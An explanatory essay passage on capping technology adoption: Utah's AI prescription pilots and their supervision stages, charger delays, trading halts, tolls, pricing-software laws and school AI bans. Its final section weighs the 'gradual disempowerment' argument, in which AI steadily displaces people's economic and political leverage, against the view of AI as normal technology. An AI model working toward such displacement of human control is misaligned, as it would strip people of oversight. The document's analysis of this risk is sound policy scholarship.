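Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which officials temporarily suspend particular state rules so that a company can test a product. Doctronic, an AI service, has used it since January 2026 to renew prescriptions. In the autumn another company, Nolla Health, started a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI examines the patient's health information and photographs of their face, then picks from a short list of skin treatments.

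Doctors' supervision of the AI loosens in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology, on Nolla | Utah Office of AI Policy, on such pilots generally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription |
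| 2 | Doctors review decisions daily, after the fact, for 500 patients | Doctors review decisions weekly, after the fact |
| 3 | Doctors review a sample each week | Auditors check at least 10 percent each month |

In the state's version, a company can apply for stage 2 only if doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant.

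These stages are good at finding common errors but worse at finding rare ones. If a serious error affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that none of 500 patients will experience it. But a larger sample would eventually find such errors, because each one appears in somebody's record.

Results from the first patients cannot show effects that depend on the adoption share. The approved treatments include clindamycin, an antibiotic. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics as more people use them, so easier prescriptions could make the drug less effective for everyone, including people who don't use the app. Five hundred patients are about 0.02 percent of Utah's adults, too few to have a measurable effect on resistance. Patients might also learn from one another which answers lead to a prescription, which the first hundred had no chance to do. The companies report how often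 doctors agree with the AI, how often it hands over to a person, and what users complain about. These measures describe individual cases, so they could all look excellent while resistance spread.

Releasing the tool by place instead of by number of patients would help. Five hundred users in a town of 5,000 would give an adoption share of 10 percent, and researchers could compare that town with others, as in the saturation designs described earlier. Resistance would still take longer to appear than a one-year pilot allows, and the Nolla pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

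In the renewal pilot, Doctronic's agreement originally let it move to the next phase after doctors had reviewed 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the about 190 medicines on the list. The state now requires 250 for each group of medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made between January and September. Doctronic says that its AI agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and caused no harm.

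An early update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious incidents. According to the update, most measures of benefit, including economic and public-health outcomes, would come in later phases. That order makes sense for protecting individual patients, but it means the state starts looking for wider effects only as it relaxes supervision.

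*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, and warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill and that each agreement is a controlled test. Both can be right, because the board is worried about what happens after that review ends. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, makes the same complaint about pilots in which human review becomes occasional.

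A company can outgrow this kind of limit without breaking any rule. Each agreement covers one company, so ten companies could each start with 100 patients, and no one has capped the total. Utah has already approved two more refill services. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic was in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming, and quotes health-law professor Michelle Mello warning that one approval can quickly lead to far more AI in healthcare than anyone first intended.

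### Random delays for car chargers

Sometimes the number of adopters matters less than whether they all act at once. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* normally require home and workplace car chargers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before acting. Chargers must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and it must be possible to change the maximum remotely. According to the law firm CMS's *The future is smart*, the government's purpose was to keep the grid stable.

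The same regulations create part of the need for the delay. They require chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can change these hours, but if most keep them, 10 p.m. becomes a common signal like the one that synchronised the ten thousand heaters.

Suppose a million electric car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, are set to start at 10 o'clock. Without a delay, demand jumps by 7,000 megawatts at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 700 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. The increase still reaches 7,000 megawatts after ten minutes, so the delay doesn't help if a local cable can't carry the full load.

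The protection also shrinks as more people buy chargers. With three million chargers, the 600-second delay would let demand rise by 2,100 megawatts a minute. Extending the delay to 1,800 seconds would bring the rate back to 700 megawatts a minute. The longer delay allowed by the rule can therefore offset a threefold rise in adoption, but beyond that the government would need new equipment or another method.

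Manufacturers have to build the delay into chargers before selling them, which avoids a repeat of Germany's retrofit of solar panels that people already owned. The main gap is that chargers don't have to wait if they are in a scheme that lets an energy company shift customers' demand, an exemption described in the manufacturer myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*. The exemption makes sense because an energy company may need chargers to respond immediately in an emergency. But as more owners join such schemes, the grid depends less on random delays and more on a few companies not sending the same instruction to everybody.

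### Trading halts

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts. Under the current rule, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent, the market closes until the next day. The halts apply to every exchange, since a halt on one alone would send sellers to another.

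In the earlier model of portfolio insurance, prices fell much further when buyers were scarce. A trading halt is supposed to give buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't cancel anyone's plan to sell, and a fund following a rule will still want to sell when trading resumes.

Market-wide trading halts have a mixed record. They first came into force on 27 October 1997, when trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 350 points. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in less than half an hour and the market closed early. In March 2020 the 7 percent halt stopped trading on four days, and on none of them did the fall reach 13 percent, though nobody knows what would have happened without the halt.

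Traders can also anticipate a halt and sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Once prices had fallen 5 percent, anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to hurry, because a further fall of 2 points would close the market. Economists call this the magnet effect. The American limits are further apart, which probably weakens the effect.

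Utah's pilots have an emergency stop as well. A severe adverse event or critical failure pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns every case to human doctors. This is easy with a few hundred patients. But if the AI handled 5,000 prescriptions a day and a doctor needed three minutes for each, the stop would create 250 hours of extra work a day. That would require about 31 full-time doctors, available without warning. An emergency stop may therefore become unusable as adoption grows, even if regulators tested it when adoption was low.

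### Charging for the spillover

A toll leaves the choice to each person but makes them pay for the delay they cause others. If $x$ drivers use a road and each trip takes $t(x)$ minutes, they spend $x\,t(x)$ minutes in total. One more driver adds

$$t(x) + x\,t'(x).$$

The first term is the driver's own trip. The second is the delay to everyone else, so the toll should be

$$\tau = x\,t'(x),$$

converted into money. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charges of this kind in 1920.

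In the back-street example, adopters' trips take $30 + 10a$ minutes, so the toll is worth $10a$ minutes. The toll lowers adoption from 50 percent to 25 percent, where it is worth 2.5 minutes and the average trip is shortest. If people value a minute at 20 cents, the toll is 50 cents. In the original commuting example, each adopter saves 5 minutes but causes 10 minutes of delay. A toll worth 10 minutes would stop everyone from using the app, and trips would stay at 35 minutes.

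The back-street example shows one reason tolls are unpopular. Adopters drive for 32.5 minutes and pay a toll equivalent to another 2.5, which brings their total to the same 35 minutes that everyone else drives. No commuter is better off than before. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, so people benefit only if the city spends it on something they want.

Stockholm provides unusually good evidence that charges change behaviour, because the city introduced a charge, removed it and then brought it back. When it began charging cars to enter or leave the inner city in January 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of that traffic returned when the seven-month trial ended, and traffic fell again after the charge became permanent in August 2007. Drivers could legally avoid the charge by using cars that ran on alternative fuels, which were exempt at first. These cars' share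 of the traffic grew several-fold, partly because of other incentives, until the government withdrew the exemption.

Stockholm charges drivers for crossing a boundary, which cameras can detect. A city can't easily charge people for having a navigation app, and it shouldn't, because the harm comes from driving down the back street. Setting the price is harder. A city that based the toll on a trial with 1 percent adoption would set it at the equivalent of 0.1 minutes, which is 25 times too low. It can correct this by raising the toll as traffic grows, but that works only for spillovers it can measure, and nobody has a formula for the trust that an honest applicant loses when others use AI to write their cover letters.

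### Rules on shared pricing software

American lawmakers have concentrated on rival firms that use the same pricing program. The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a settlement with the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to calculate current rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

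A New York State law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that analyses data from several owners and recommends prices. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits businesses from using a "common pricing algorithm", one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits them from coercing others into accepting the algorithm's recommended prices.

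These rules suit a market where one vendor pools landlords' confidential data. They might do little about the German petrol stations, where every price is already public and the software probably keeps prices up by quickly matching rivals' cuts. Two stations could buy software from different vendors, share no data, and still have no reason to cut prices.

A limit on how often firms can change prices would address that. In Western Australia, petrol stations must announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. Under such a rule, a station in the earlier two-station example that cut its price by a cent would have all the customers for a whole day. It would earn an extra €400, enough to make up for eight days at the lower margin, which would restore the incentive to compete. But firms can adapt to this kind of rule too. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) found that stations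 in Perth gradually settled into a regular weekly pattern of price rises under the rule, with BP leading and the others following, and that margins grew. The stations did this without an algorithm, over several years, using a public record of one another's prices.

### Bans in schools

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York paused it for one year in elementary and middle schools. High schools may use AI only in certain courses and pilot programmes, with exceptions for students with disabilities (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). Los Angeles has installed software that blocks generative AI on all student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

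Schools struggle to define what an AI ban covers, even on their own devices. New York planned to switch off the AI features of roughly 38 educational products and to drop any product whose AI it couldn't switch off, according to Education Week (2026). But Google's search page shows an AI summary by default, and Los Angeles has told students not to interact with it. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education professor Victor Lee doubts that a district can simply turn generative AI off. Parent campaigner Kelly Clancy responds that districts should still try, and that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

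The larger gap is at home, where students can still use AI on their own phones and accounts, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. If a student already did four fifths of their AI-assisted work on a phone, a perfect block on the school laptop would remove at most one fifth of it, yet the school's records would show that use had fallen to zero.

There is little evidence on compliance so far. Gould (2026), in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, interviewed students a month into the New York pause. They described AI-made slideshows, quizzes and posters, all from teachers and administrators, who are still allowed to use AI for planning. A few interviews with critics of AI can't show how many students obey the rule. One student said that two years earlier a teacher had wrongly accused her of using AI, so in schools, as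 with cover letters, non-adopters can lose credibility because other people use AI.

Before their AI moratoriums, the New York and Los Angeles school districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. Within months, New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

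On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide over privacy concerns, and the block lasted about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a new version of their software. After that the difference disappeared. Italians also began using more tools that disguise a computer's location, such as virtual private networks (VPNs). The researchers suggest that programmers spent the two days finding a way around the block.

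That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Releases are rare, the programmers' total activity didn't fall, and programmers with no listed organisation showed no effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, which could explain why the ban had its effect mainly at work. *Beyond Code* (2025), using a different measure, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 percent just after the ban, and finds that searches for VPNs returned to normal once it ended. The ban therefore seems to have reduced some people's use and displaced other people's, but searches for VPNs can't show how many were in each group.

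### Can a whole society limit adoption?

All these measures require someone to control a point that adopters must pass through, such as a charger factory, an exchange or a licensing office. Researchers disagree about whether societies will keep control of enough of these points as AI spreads.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the pessimistic case. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, each firm or state has a reason to hand over another function, and those that refuse fall behind rivals that don't. This can happen without any single step being a mistake or any AI system rebelling. Each step also makes adoption harder to limit, because people have less bargaining power and those who profit have more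 money to spend on opposing limits.

It is the commuting example on a larger scale. The argument's strength is that it explains why good intentions and well-behaved AI systems might not be enough.

One objection is that people don't hold power only through their work. Pensioners vote and own shares, and the law protects both rights. Those who agree with Kulveit can answer that legal rights last only while somebody has a reason to respect them, and that governments funded by oil instead of taxes are often less accountable. Another objection is that AI systems which faithfully served their users would warn them about the trend and help them organise against it. This may be the hardest objection to answer, but a driver who fully understands the commuting example still saves 5 minutes by using the app, so advice helps only if it leads to a binding agreement.

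The argument also assumes that competition overrides caution nearly everywhere, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and that changing organisations to use those products is slower still. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to adopt AI at a similar pace, most slowly where errors are dangerous. They also point out that carelessness can be bad for business, since some self-driving car companies that had serious accidents lost their place in the market to more careful ones. On this view, societies have time to adapt and should use it to become more resilient instead of trying to restrict the technology.

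The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption doesn't have to wait for institutions, because professionals can open a chatbot themselves. An AI model runs on a phone that people already own, whereas electric motors needed new factories. Even adoption that takes decades may leave little time before harm begins, if a small share of adopters can cause it. Portfolio insurance covered only 2 to 3 percent of the stock market, and in the Pasadena simulation 17 percent of drivers were enough to fill the side streets.

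Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. In the Census survey, about a quarter of American businesses used AI in October, and executives in another survey used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, which looks like normal diffusion. In Utah, which had removed the legal obstacle, the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. Caution, paperwork and patients' habits seem to have slowed adoption there more than any cap did.

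The way that pilot began fits Kulveit's account better. A state office with a legal duty to foster innovation approved it before the medical board had heard of it, and other companies and states soon showed interest. METR struggled to find programmers who would work without AI, even for pay, which suggests that individual adoption can become hard to reverse within a year or two. The school bans count against the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, because two very large institutions that had become more open to AI changed course under pressure from parents. But schools face little of the competition the argument is about. A law firm or software company that bans AI might soon lose clients to a rival, while a school district doesn't lose its pupils that quickly.

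Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how fast adoption spreads, and Kulveit and colleagues with where it leads. Slow adoption could still end in the same place if the incentive to hand over one more function persisted. Growth figures can't show whether it would. A more informative study would follow competing firms in one industry after some had restricted AI, to see whether those firms kept the restriction and stayed in business.
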